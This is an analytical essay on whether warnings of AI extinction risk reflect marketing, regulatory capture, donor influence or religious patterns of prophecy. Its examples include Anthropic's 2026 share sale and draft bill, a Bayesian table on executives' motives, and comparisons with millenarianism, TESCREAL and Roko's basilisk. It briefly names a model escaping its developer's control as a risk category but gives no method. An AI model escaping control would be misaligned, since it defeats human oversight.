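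Anthropic's prospectus for its November share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading and later slipped towards $1 trillion. The warning evidently didn't put investors off, though nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without it. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to people who buy their shares, so Anthropic may have had little choice about including the warning.

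A reputation for caution is a different kind of advertisement. Carmakers advertise airbags, even though this reminds buyers that cars crash. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which pushes other companies to copy those practices. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" for marketing and is now dropping it. If safety were only marketing, we would expect a company to abandon it once it cost more than it earned.

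### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described one way this can happen. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day.

Andreessen (2023) applied the model to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI will cause a disaster unless governments restrict it. His bootleggers are executives who would profit if the restrictions protected them from start-ups and open-source software, which anyone can download and modify. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made a narrower accusation in *The Australian Financial Review*. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source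 AI, and were spreading fear of human extinction to justify burdensome licensing rules.

Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he would lose money if strict rules held them back. He also goes further than Yandle by questioning the Baptists' motives as well. In the same essay, Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, he says he wouldn't normally do this, but he considers them unscientific and extreme enough to justify it. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, another investment firm, argues that he psychoanalyses worried people instead of addressing the risk.

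The bootlegger theory predicts that big AI companies will ask for strict rules and welcome them. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders asked for strong public oversight of superintelligence, but according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*, they opposed licences and audits for any AI below that level. Their proposal would therefore have spared both the start-ups that a bootlegger would want to burden and everything OpenAI was selling at the time.

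When lawmakers proposed binding rules, the companies mostly resisted. Calo points out that Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement, also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulations there became too burdensome. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Leading the Future, a political committee that started in 2025 with more than $100 million, campaigns against candidates who favour strict AI laws. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. If companies had spread fear to get strict laws, they would be very unlikely to spend so much to prevent them.

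Anthropic seems to fit the theory better, but the evidence is mixed. It has supported some AI safety laws, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that favors AI regulation. Futurism observed in June that a pause would secure Anthropic's lead, since its models were by then widely considered the best. But in October Politico obtained a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and critics mainly faulted it for being too weak.

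Under Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. To Hashim, the draft read like business interests winning out over safety.

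Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only put existing proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By the end of November, Amodei was writing that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

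An industry can capture regulation by getting heavy rules that rivals can't meet, or light rules that prevent heavier ones. Bootleggers need heavy rules, and public alarm helps them get those. Alarm mostly gets in the way of a company that wants light rules, because frightened voters want strict ones. The leaked draft is much better evidence of an attempt to get light rules than heavy ones, so it does little to explain why Anthropic would frighten people.

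### What donors paid for

Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink that rich donors built the field that produces warnings of AI doom. She holds three of them responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in fraud.

Donors paid for much of the work on AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its published grants include $55 million in 2019 to set up CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and about $5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety. Although worried about AI, it also helped fund its development, giving $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency.

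People disagree about how much this money influences Washington. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that these fellows would steer lawmakers towards focusing on the risk of extinction and supporting licensing rules that suit the largest companies. Defenders reply that Congress has few technical experts of its own, and that the offices decide what the fellows work on. A fair test would compare the bills written by offices that had fellows with those written by similar offices that didn't.

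Donors could have helped spread the belief by letting people who were already worried work on AI risk full time while equally able sceptics did something else. They can't have created it, because it is decades older than their grants. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's FTX in November 2022 offers a rough test of their influence. It removed one of the field's largest sources of money, yet alarm surged the following spring. The test is rough because other donors remained and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 too.

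The money on the other side is far greater.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | more than $0.5 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's three grants above, together | about $0.09 billion |
| Leading the Future's starting funds, 2025 | more than $0.1 billion |
| Investment in generative AI, 2023 | $25.2 billion |
| Anthropic's market value, late November 2026 | over $1,000 billion |

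The largest of these donations, the cryptocurrency gift, equals about 2% of one year's investment in generative AI. If money alone determined belief, hardly anyone would fear AI. But the comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because investors' money mostly goes to computers and salaries, while much of the donors' money pays for research and advocacy about risk. Political spending is a closer comparison, and a single industry-backed committee started with more money than Open Philanthropy's three grants combined.

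Some funders of warnings about AI have also invested in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and FTX later bought $500 million of its shares. A funder who owns part of an AI company has a financial interest on each side of the question.

### Fame, posts and books

Individuals can gain from alarm even if their employers don't. Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller. Jacob Coxon went from being a little-known researcher to appearing on national television within days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and demand for these presumably rises with concern about safety.

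Sceptics can also benefit professionally from their arguments. Bender and Hanna sell a book about AI hype, and Weiss-Blatt introduced her *Freethink* article as part of a forthcoming book.

A person's gains from warning of doom have to be weighed against what they gave up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later withdrew the condition, and he kept the shares. He then led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, which made him much better known than he had been at OpenAI. His refusal makes greed an unlikely motive, but it doesn't rule out a wish to be admired.

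The evidence about Coxon is thinner. He left ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Technology companies usually give new employees no shares until they have stayed for a year, and Tenbarge relays a report that he had been there for about six weeks, or a few months at most. So he gave up a valuable job, but perhaps few shares he already owned. Geoffrey Hinton was already famous and near the end of his career when he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, so neither fame nor money explains his warnings very well.

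People whom AI companies would hire could also earn far more by building AI than by working for a charity that warns about it. But for others, campaigning might be the best career available.

Diana Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, asks why AI companies don't shut down if extinction is imminent. This is a reasonable question for executives who say they fear their own products. Amodei answers that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A sincere person could believe this, but a company that wanted to keep its profits would say the same thing. His answer is therefore weak evidence of his motives, and giving something up would be stronger evidence.

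### Three events in November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the centre's three charges: that Anthropic warns AI might soon improve itself without human control, but presents the same ability to investors as a core advantage; that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous; and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel prizewinning economist Oliver Hart. On the day of the share sale, more than a hundred protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters.

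The first charge is the advertising hypothesis, which holds that warnings of doom are part of Anthropic's sales pitch. It is made by people who themselves think AI could kill everyone. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety campaigners serve the AI industry, since they tried to discredit one of its richest companies just as it was raising money. The Center for AI Safety did not spare Anthropic even though its own funder, Moskovitz, had invested in the company. Some signatories had commercial reasons to join. They included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open-source models. This coalition of moral critics and business rivals resembles Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, except that its target was a company that sells itself as safe.

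On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is very substantial when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

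Advertising explains the delay less well than it explains the June blog post, because a delay could let a rival get ahead, while a blog post risks little. The announcement also came eleven days after trading began, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares. Capture explains the delay only together with the law Amodei proposed in the same essay, which would limit the speed of AI development. A company that has already slowed down gains if its rivals must do the same. The simplest reading is that Amodei is worried enough to give up some of his lead, but not enough to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the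 Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

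A shared limit would be an odd choice for a bootlegger, since it would stop the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. It could still favour large companies if proving the safeguards were expensive. Advertising explains the proposal better. OpenAI doesn't have to do anything until its rivals agree, and readers learn that the company expects to build something that may be beyond human understanding. But two worried people would propose the same thing if they thought it was useless for one company to slow down by itself. Brockman's support for a committee that fights strict AI laws counts against this more generous reading, although someone could consistently oppose particular laws and favour an agreement among companies.

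### When a motive matters

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, complains that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Critics can make some such accusation about almost anything an AI company does, calling its support for a law capture and its opposition greed. Andreessen likewise has money at stake in the belief that AI is safe. Since he and Amodei have financial motives for opposite claims, such a motive can't by itself show that a claim is false.

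A speaker's motives affect how much we should learn from what they say. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is serious, and then an AI executive warns about it. Executives who say what they think would warn 80% of the time if the risk is serious and 20% of the time if it isn't. Others would warn, or keep quiet, whatever they thought. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new estimate for different mixes of these executives.

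| Executives | Estimate after a warning |
|---|---|
| All say what they think | 31% |
| Half would keep quiet whatever they thought | 31% |
| A quarter would keep quiet and a quarter would warn, whatever they thought | 17% |
| Half would warn whatever they thought | 14% |
| All would warn whatever they thought | 10% |

An executive's warning loses value only to the extent that some executives would give it even if they didn't believe it. Pressure to keep quiet makes warnings rarer but no less informative. So opposing motives don't simply cancel out, and a listener needs to know how common each is.

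Motives matter most when an insider reports something that outsiders can't check, such as how an unreleased model behaves. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's risk reports have this weakness. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) quotes him as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

His remedy is to give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But evaluators can have motives too. Under the draft law Anthropic showed to Congress, AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on results. A company could still look for a more lenient evaluator the following year, so it matters who chooses the evaluators as well as who pays them.

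## The comparison with religious prophecy

Some scholars think talk of superintelligence repeats a very old story, in which the present world is about to end and a different one will replace it. The early research behind this view was mostly about people who looked forward to intelligent machines, but critics now apply it to people who fear them.

### Doctrines of the end

Eschatology is doctrine about how history or the world ends and what follows. *Millenarianism* (Svenungsson, 2022) treats apocalypticism as one kind of eschatology, and millenarianism as one kind of apocalypticism. People with apocalyptic beliefs think history follows a fixed course, the present age is close to a crisis, and good will triumph after a judgement of evil. Millenarians also expect a period of peace on Earth. The term "millenarianism" refers to the thousand years in the Book of Revelation when Satan is chained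 and resurrected martyrs reign with Christ.

Other scholars use these words more loosely. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), a dictionary entry by a research centre that studies such movements, counts belief in an impending or possible global catastrophe as apocalyptic, even when the belief is secular. By that definition, everyone who thinks AI might cause human extinction or who fears nuclear war has an apocalyptic belief. Hardly any of these people meet Svenungsson's definition, because they don't expect good to triumph.

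Millenarianism in the broader sense is the expectation of an imminent, total transformation of the world that saves a group collectively. Its best-known account is by the British historian Norman Cohn, who interrogated members of the SS after the Second World War and then traced the history of medieval prophets and their followers in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957). According to Cohn, the salvation that millenarians expect has five marks:

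- **Collective:** the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- **Earthly:** it happens in this world, not in a heaven elsewhere.
- **Imminent:** it will come soon and suddenly.
- **Total:** it makes life perfect, not just better.
- **Miraculous:** supernatural powers bring it about or help to.

The radical Protestants who took over the German city of Münster in 1534 show all five. Their prophet announced that God would destroy the rest of the world by Easter and spare only the people in the city, who would live there in a kingdom of saints.

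Cohn also saw this pattern in Nazism and Soviet communism, which replaced God with theories of race or history. *Norman Cohn*, in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, explains that some historians objected to Cohn's psychoanalytic speculations, and that he later decided psychoanalysis couldn't explain social movements. But scholars kept applying the category to movements without a god. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) describes how Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of new religions, widened it to include salvation in heaven and groups that expect rescue by aliens.

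### Heaven in a computer

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most influential comparison between religious prophecy and predictions about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

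*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the parallel in more detail. Moravec and Kurzweil feel trapped by the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expect machine intelligence to improve at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses ours, at a moment they call the Singularity. At about the same time, they expect people to learn to copy their minds into machines, where they can live for ever as software. They also expect powerful computers to recreate the dead by simulating their personalities, and minds eventually to spread through the universe and turn its matter into one enormous thinking computer. Moravec and Kurzweil consider all this both good and inevitable. Kurzweil argues that it is inevitable because of a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which extends the past growth of computing power to orderly systems in general.

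Geraci's main subjects were therefore optimists. Moravec thought that robots would give people a comfortable life like that in the Garden of Eden, and that antisocial software would disappear because nobody would buy it. Some of the less prominent writers Geraci discusses were exceptions. Hugo de Garis, for instance, predicted a terrible war over whether to build godlike machines. But the "apocalypse" in Geraci's title is mostly good news, as it was for early Christians.

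Geraci's evidence about how the idea spread also concerns hope more than fear. In a survey he promoted on robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one of these books. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places on the graduate course at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. Professional researchers seemed less interested. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed such claims.

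A critic who cites this research against AI doomers has to show that the pattern holds even when nobody expects a heaven. An extract from a later book by Geraci, published by ThePrint, suggests that it doesn't. Geraci writes that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are more correctly "eschatological", because they show the end of the old world without the beginning of a new and better one. A forecast that AI will kill everyone also describes an end with no better world after it.

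### Likeness of form

A person who calls fear of AI religious may mean that it has the form of a religious belief, that it developed historically from one, or that it does for people what a religion does. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, a funeral for a pet has the form of a religious ceremony, but the family may not believe in an afterlife.

To show that AI warnings share the form of religious prophecy, a critic should choose the relevant features before looking at AI, and then check that ordinary warnings lack them. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) does the first half of this test. It lists six stages found in most millenarian stories, then finds a version of each in talk about AI. The last column of the table adds who mostly believes each part.

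| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | Who mostly believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Optimists |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their mortal bodies | Optimists |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is in upheaval | Both |
| Existential risk | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | Doomers |
| Intervention | A few technologists solve the alignment problem | Both, with different confidence |
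| Utopia | Superintelligence brings abundance and digital immortality | Optimists |

The six stages fit well only because Thelot combines the beliefs of two groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the story to end at the fourth stage unless people stop it. Thelot also describes the cataclysm as "necessary for the arrival of paradise", but doomers don't think extinction leads to paradise.

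Thelot doesn't check whether other ideas have the same form, and many do. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century theologian, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and thought the third was about to begin. *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has announced an "intelligence age" to follow the agrarian and industrial ages. People have divided history into three parts for many reasons, so the similarity doesn't show that Altman borrowed from Joachim.

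### Historical descent

To show that one idea descends from another, a historian needs evidence of borrowing, such as letters, reading lists or an author's acknowledgement. Historians can also compare cultures with similar technology but different religions.

Geraci argues that the wish to upload minds descends from Christianity, and he supports this by comparing the United States with Japan. He concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish by studying ancient Christianity, but thinks the connection is visible in hindsight. In Japan, the Shinto tradition finds spiritual power in natural and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. Geraci connects this with Japan's readiness to welcome robots into everyday life, without stories about escaping the body. The comparison suggests that religion affects what people hope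 for from machines. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and Geraci didn't compare how much their people feared extinction. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali also criticizes Geraci's account for considering religion without race.

The best evidence that religion influenced the risk argument itself comes from Norbert Wiener, who stated part of the argument in 1960. Arc points out that his 1964 book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, grew out of lectures on science and religion. A golem is a clay creature in Jewish legend that a holy text brings to life, and Wiener used it as his central metaphor for intelligent machines. He also compared the misuse of automation to the sin of sorcery. Religion clearly affected how Wiener thought about the problem, but the legends he used are about a servant that gets out of control,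 not the end of the world.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh makes a weaker claim. In a 2020 passage quoted in Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations Between Enchantment and Enhancement*, he writes that transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits through technology, usually distance themselves from religion, but that science fiction and ancient religious and philosophical ideas still "inevitably play a role" in such discussions. This may well be true, but it would be true of most discussions about the distant future, and it doesn't show where any particular idea came from.

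Upbringing is another possible route. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong, the rationalist forum that Yudkowsky founded, 84% of those who answered had no religious beliefs, but only 30% came from non-religious families. Most members may therefore have encountered religious ideas as children. But so did most other people their age in the United States, and the survey doesn't show that members with religious parents worried more about AI.

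The much more recent shift from hope about AI to fear of it is well documented. Yudkowsky's research organisation, MIRI, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at first he wanted to bring about superintelligence quickly. He changed his mind when he concluded that a superintelligence would not be kind to people unless somebody worked out how to make it so. The optimists' heaven and Yudkowsky's fear thus come partly from the same community, and an argument about the goals of machines led from one to the other.

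### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have made this common history the centre of their criticism. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live much longer.
- **Extropianism:** people should settle space and become, or create, new kinds of mind.
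- **Singularitarianism:** people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism:** a near-synonym of extropianism.
- **Rationalism:** the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve people's reasoning.
- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence and reason to do the most good.
- **Longtermism:** effects on the distant future matter enormously in ethics.

The ancestor that most concerns Gebru and Torres is eugenics rather than religion. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind the race to build human-level AI to twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability persist in the movement to build it. Transhumanism has a documented link to eugenics, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism"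 in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. That link is evidence about where the hope of enhancing human beings came from, but it is much less informative about the fear that a machine will resist being switched off, which does not depend on wanting better humans.

Torres adds a comparison with religion. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres writes that powerful people in Silicon Valley believe both that digital minds will inevitably replace biological ones within decades and that this would be good. Torres therefore regards doomers and accelerationists as close relatives. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres says that "family disputes can be vicious" but that relatives still share most other beliefs.

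Torres's evidence about Yudkowsky is a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky said he would accept the sacrifice of humanity if it were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that people don't face this choice now. So he does believe a paradise without humans is possible. But he denies that the technology now in prospect leads there, and he campaigns against building it, which would make no sense if he thought the outcome was inevitable.

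In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym is useful for describing assumptions that Yudkowsky and the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen share. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in elections and free speech. Brennan objects to treating everyone who accepts one part of the bundle as accepting all of it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

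Brennan also notes Torres's own warning that, if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if". Torres wants to slow or stop technological innovation to prevent this. Judged by form alone, the warning is at least as apocalyptic as many of those Torres criticises.

### Meaning, community and mission

Religions give many people a sense of purpose, a community and a task. To find out whether fear of AI does the same, a researcher has to observe what people who fear AI do together and ask them what they would lose if they changed their minds, because reading texts about superintelligence isn't enough to settle the question.

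Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups fit it easily, because they meet to discuss how to become more than human. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein extends the comparison to the whole technology industry, which he sees as having its own deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. Epstein trained as a clergyman for people without religious belief, so he knows from practice that a community can have rituals and pastoral care without a god.

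One episode at OpenAI looks very much like a ritual. Bratton's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI for a staff retreat and burned it to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. But companies hold strange ceremonies for many reasons, and one bonfire is little evidence of what AI means to the thousands of people who work on it.

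The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where up to about 60 people discussed how technology might end suffering and death. When she told members of one discussion group that their search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it. Singler describes the mood there as "existential hope", in contrast to the "existential despair" she found in some discussions of AI on LessWrong and elsewhere online. She thinks both moods grow out of anxiety about the present. She also saw a parallel between religious tithes and the pledge some effective altruists make to give away at least 10% of their income.

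Singler's main example of despair is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 Roko, a LessWrong member, imagined a future superintelligence that wants to end suffering. Since people suffer and die while they wait for it, it has a reason to make them build it sooner. It might do so by punishing everyone who knew it could exist but did not help, and could punish even the dead by tormenting simulated copies of them. The threat can only influence people who have heard of it, so reading about the idea supposedly puts you in danger. The name comes from the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills people who meet its gaze.

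Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, but the ban made the idea more famous. Forum members noticed that it resembled Pascal's argument for believing in God, and some said it reminded them of Sunday school lessons about sin and punishment. A common reply is that punishing people after the machine exists can't make them build it any earlier.

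The basilisk's threat closely resembles hell, but the argument is almost the reverse of the usual one for AI doom. In the basilisk, the machine cares about human welfare and its threat is a reason to build it quickly, whereas doomers expect a machine that doesn't care about people and want to delay it. The episode shows that an idea about AI can frighten some people as hell frightens some believers. It doesn't show how common such fear is, because Singler mostly read what members chose to post.

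Torres describes the TESCREAL bundle as a secular religion invented by atheists whose lives lacked meaning and hope. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world at least since the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that this is natural and not sinister. Trade unions and environmental campaigns also give their members a purpose, friends and work to do. If fear of AI brings the same benefits, they may help explain why people join a campaign and stay in it. They do much less to explain why many people who take no action tell pollsters they are worried.

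### Three cases compared

The table applies Cohn's five marks to Kurzweil's singularity, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and working researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Cohn's marks describe a salvation, so where a view doesn't promise one, the table applies them to the catastrophe. The last two rows are additions to his list.

| | Kurzweil's singularity | Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Hubinger's estimate |
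|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Mostly: minds in general can live for ever | Yes: everyone dies, including those who saw it coming | Yes: all humans die |
| Earthly | Partly: it begins on Earth and moves to virtual worlds and space | Yes | Yes |
| Imminent | Yes: in 2005 Kurzweil predicted it for 2045 | Possibly: the book gives no date | Possibly: more than a 10% chance within ten years |
| Total | Yes: it ends death and transforms the universe | Yes | Yes, if it happens |
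| Miraculous | No, although it gives people godlike powers | No, although the AI has powers people can't match | No |
| Promises salvation | Yes | No | No |
| People can prevent it | No: progress is inevitable | Yes: by not building superintelligence | Yes, at least in principle |

Read strictly, Cohn's marks describe a kind of salvation. The book and the estimate have none of them because neither offers salvation, while Kurzweil's singularity has most of them. If the marks can also describe a catastrophe, the book and the estimate come close to meeting four of the five, but so would an astronomer's announcement that a large asteroid might hit the Earth next year. The looser test picks out any warning of a near, global disaster, whether religious or scientific.

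Warnings about AI most resemble religious prophecy in three ways. First, many people who warn about AI think the danger may come within a few years, much as Christ promises in the Book of Revelation that he is coming soon. Second, they expect a complete break with the past. A world without people, or one in which machines make all the decisions, would be a greater change than any war or revolution has brought. Third, a small group believes it can see what others can't. "Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for revelation, which in the Bible God gives to a chosen prophet. AI researchers have no divine source, but when they describe models their companies haven't released, the public has to take their word for it, at least for a time.

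Religious prophecy promises to save the prophet's followers, or at least the righteous, but predictions of human extinction from AI offer no such promise. In Revelation, God throws everyone whose name is missing from the book of life into a lake of fire. Thelot asks who gets to be saved by the machine. That is a reasonable question about plans to upload minds if only the rich can afford it, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill Yudkowsky as well as the people who ignored him.

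Apocalyptic believers also think suffering has a purpose, because God has arranged history so that it leads to justice, whereas the AI risk argument includes no such plan. Hubinger's 10% estimate leaves open whether the catastrophe will happen, while prophets don't usually give the Last Judgement a probability.

Finally, people could prevent the catastrophe by not building superintelligence, whereas the prophet's followers at Münster could only choose whether to be inside or outside the city walls. This doesn't separate AI doomism from every kind of millenarianism, though. CenSAMM describes an "avertive" type, studied by Wessinger and Daniel Wojcik, whose believers think the right human response can avoid the disaster, and some warnings about AI have this form. In a religious movement, that response may be prayer or repentance, whereas Yudkowsky wants a treaty and controls on computer chips.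 Someone who doesn't share his outlook can still ask whether those would work.

### Creeds and the Antichrist

People who want AI to develop faster use religious language at least as freely. Andreessen's 2023 pro-technology manifesto reads like a creed, with dozens of sentences that begin "We believe". It calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", lists the idea of existential risk among its enemies, and ends with a list of "patron saints". The Immanent Frame quotes its claim that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff". According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Andreessen for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", apparently happy to adopt his critics' label.

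Other technology leaders have talked about AI as a god or a destiny. Torres cites Altman's phrase "a magic intelligence in the sky" and Elon Musk's comparison of superintelligence to a "digital god". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Richard Sutton said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. Sutton's view fits Svenungsson's definition of apocalypticism better than Yudkowsky's does, because it includes both a fixed course of history and a good outcome. Some of this language may be only a joke or a figure of speech, as may a doomer's talk of summoning a demon.

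The investor Peter Thiel has gone much further, with an openly Christian eschatology. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before Christ returns. As Svenungsson points out, the name never occurs in the Book of Revelation, and later Christians assembled the figure from several New Testament passages. Newspapers that obtained recordings of the lectures reported that Thiel expects the Antichrist to win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety". In this account, people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI would then accept a world government that stopped scientific progress.

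Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the kind of person he had in mind. The theology in his argument isn't hidden, because he takes it directly from the Bible and Christian tradition, and he uses the argument to oppose precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on superintelligence to save the world, but to someone who accepts Thiel's account, such a ban would look like a step towards the Antichrist's rule.

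## Whether a religious pattern counts against the risk argument

Warnings about AI resemble religious prophecy in some ways. True warnings can too, so the resemblance alone is not an objection. A critic also has to claim that the seemingly technical argument contains a hidden religious belief. The full objection has three premises.

1. The case for AI risk has a religious pattern.
2. That pattern explains why people find the case convincing.
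3. At least one premise of the case rests on this appeal and not on evidence.

The conclusion is that the case is unsupported.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, comes close to making all three claims. Cegłowski thinks belief in superintelligence gives committed atheists the comforts of faith, because they imagine building an equivalent of God instead of believing in God from the start. In his account, the machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, the fate of the world depends on acting now, and the believers need money. He adds that arguments which appeal to religious instincts are hard to uproot. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk a decade later, in June.

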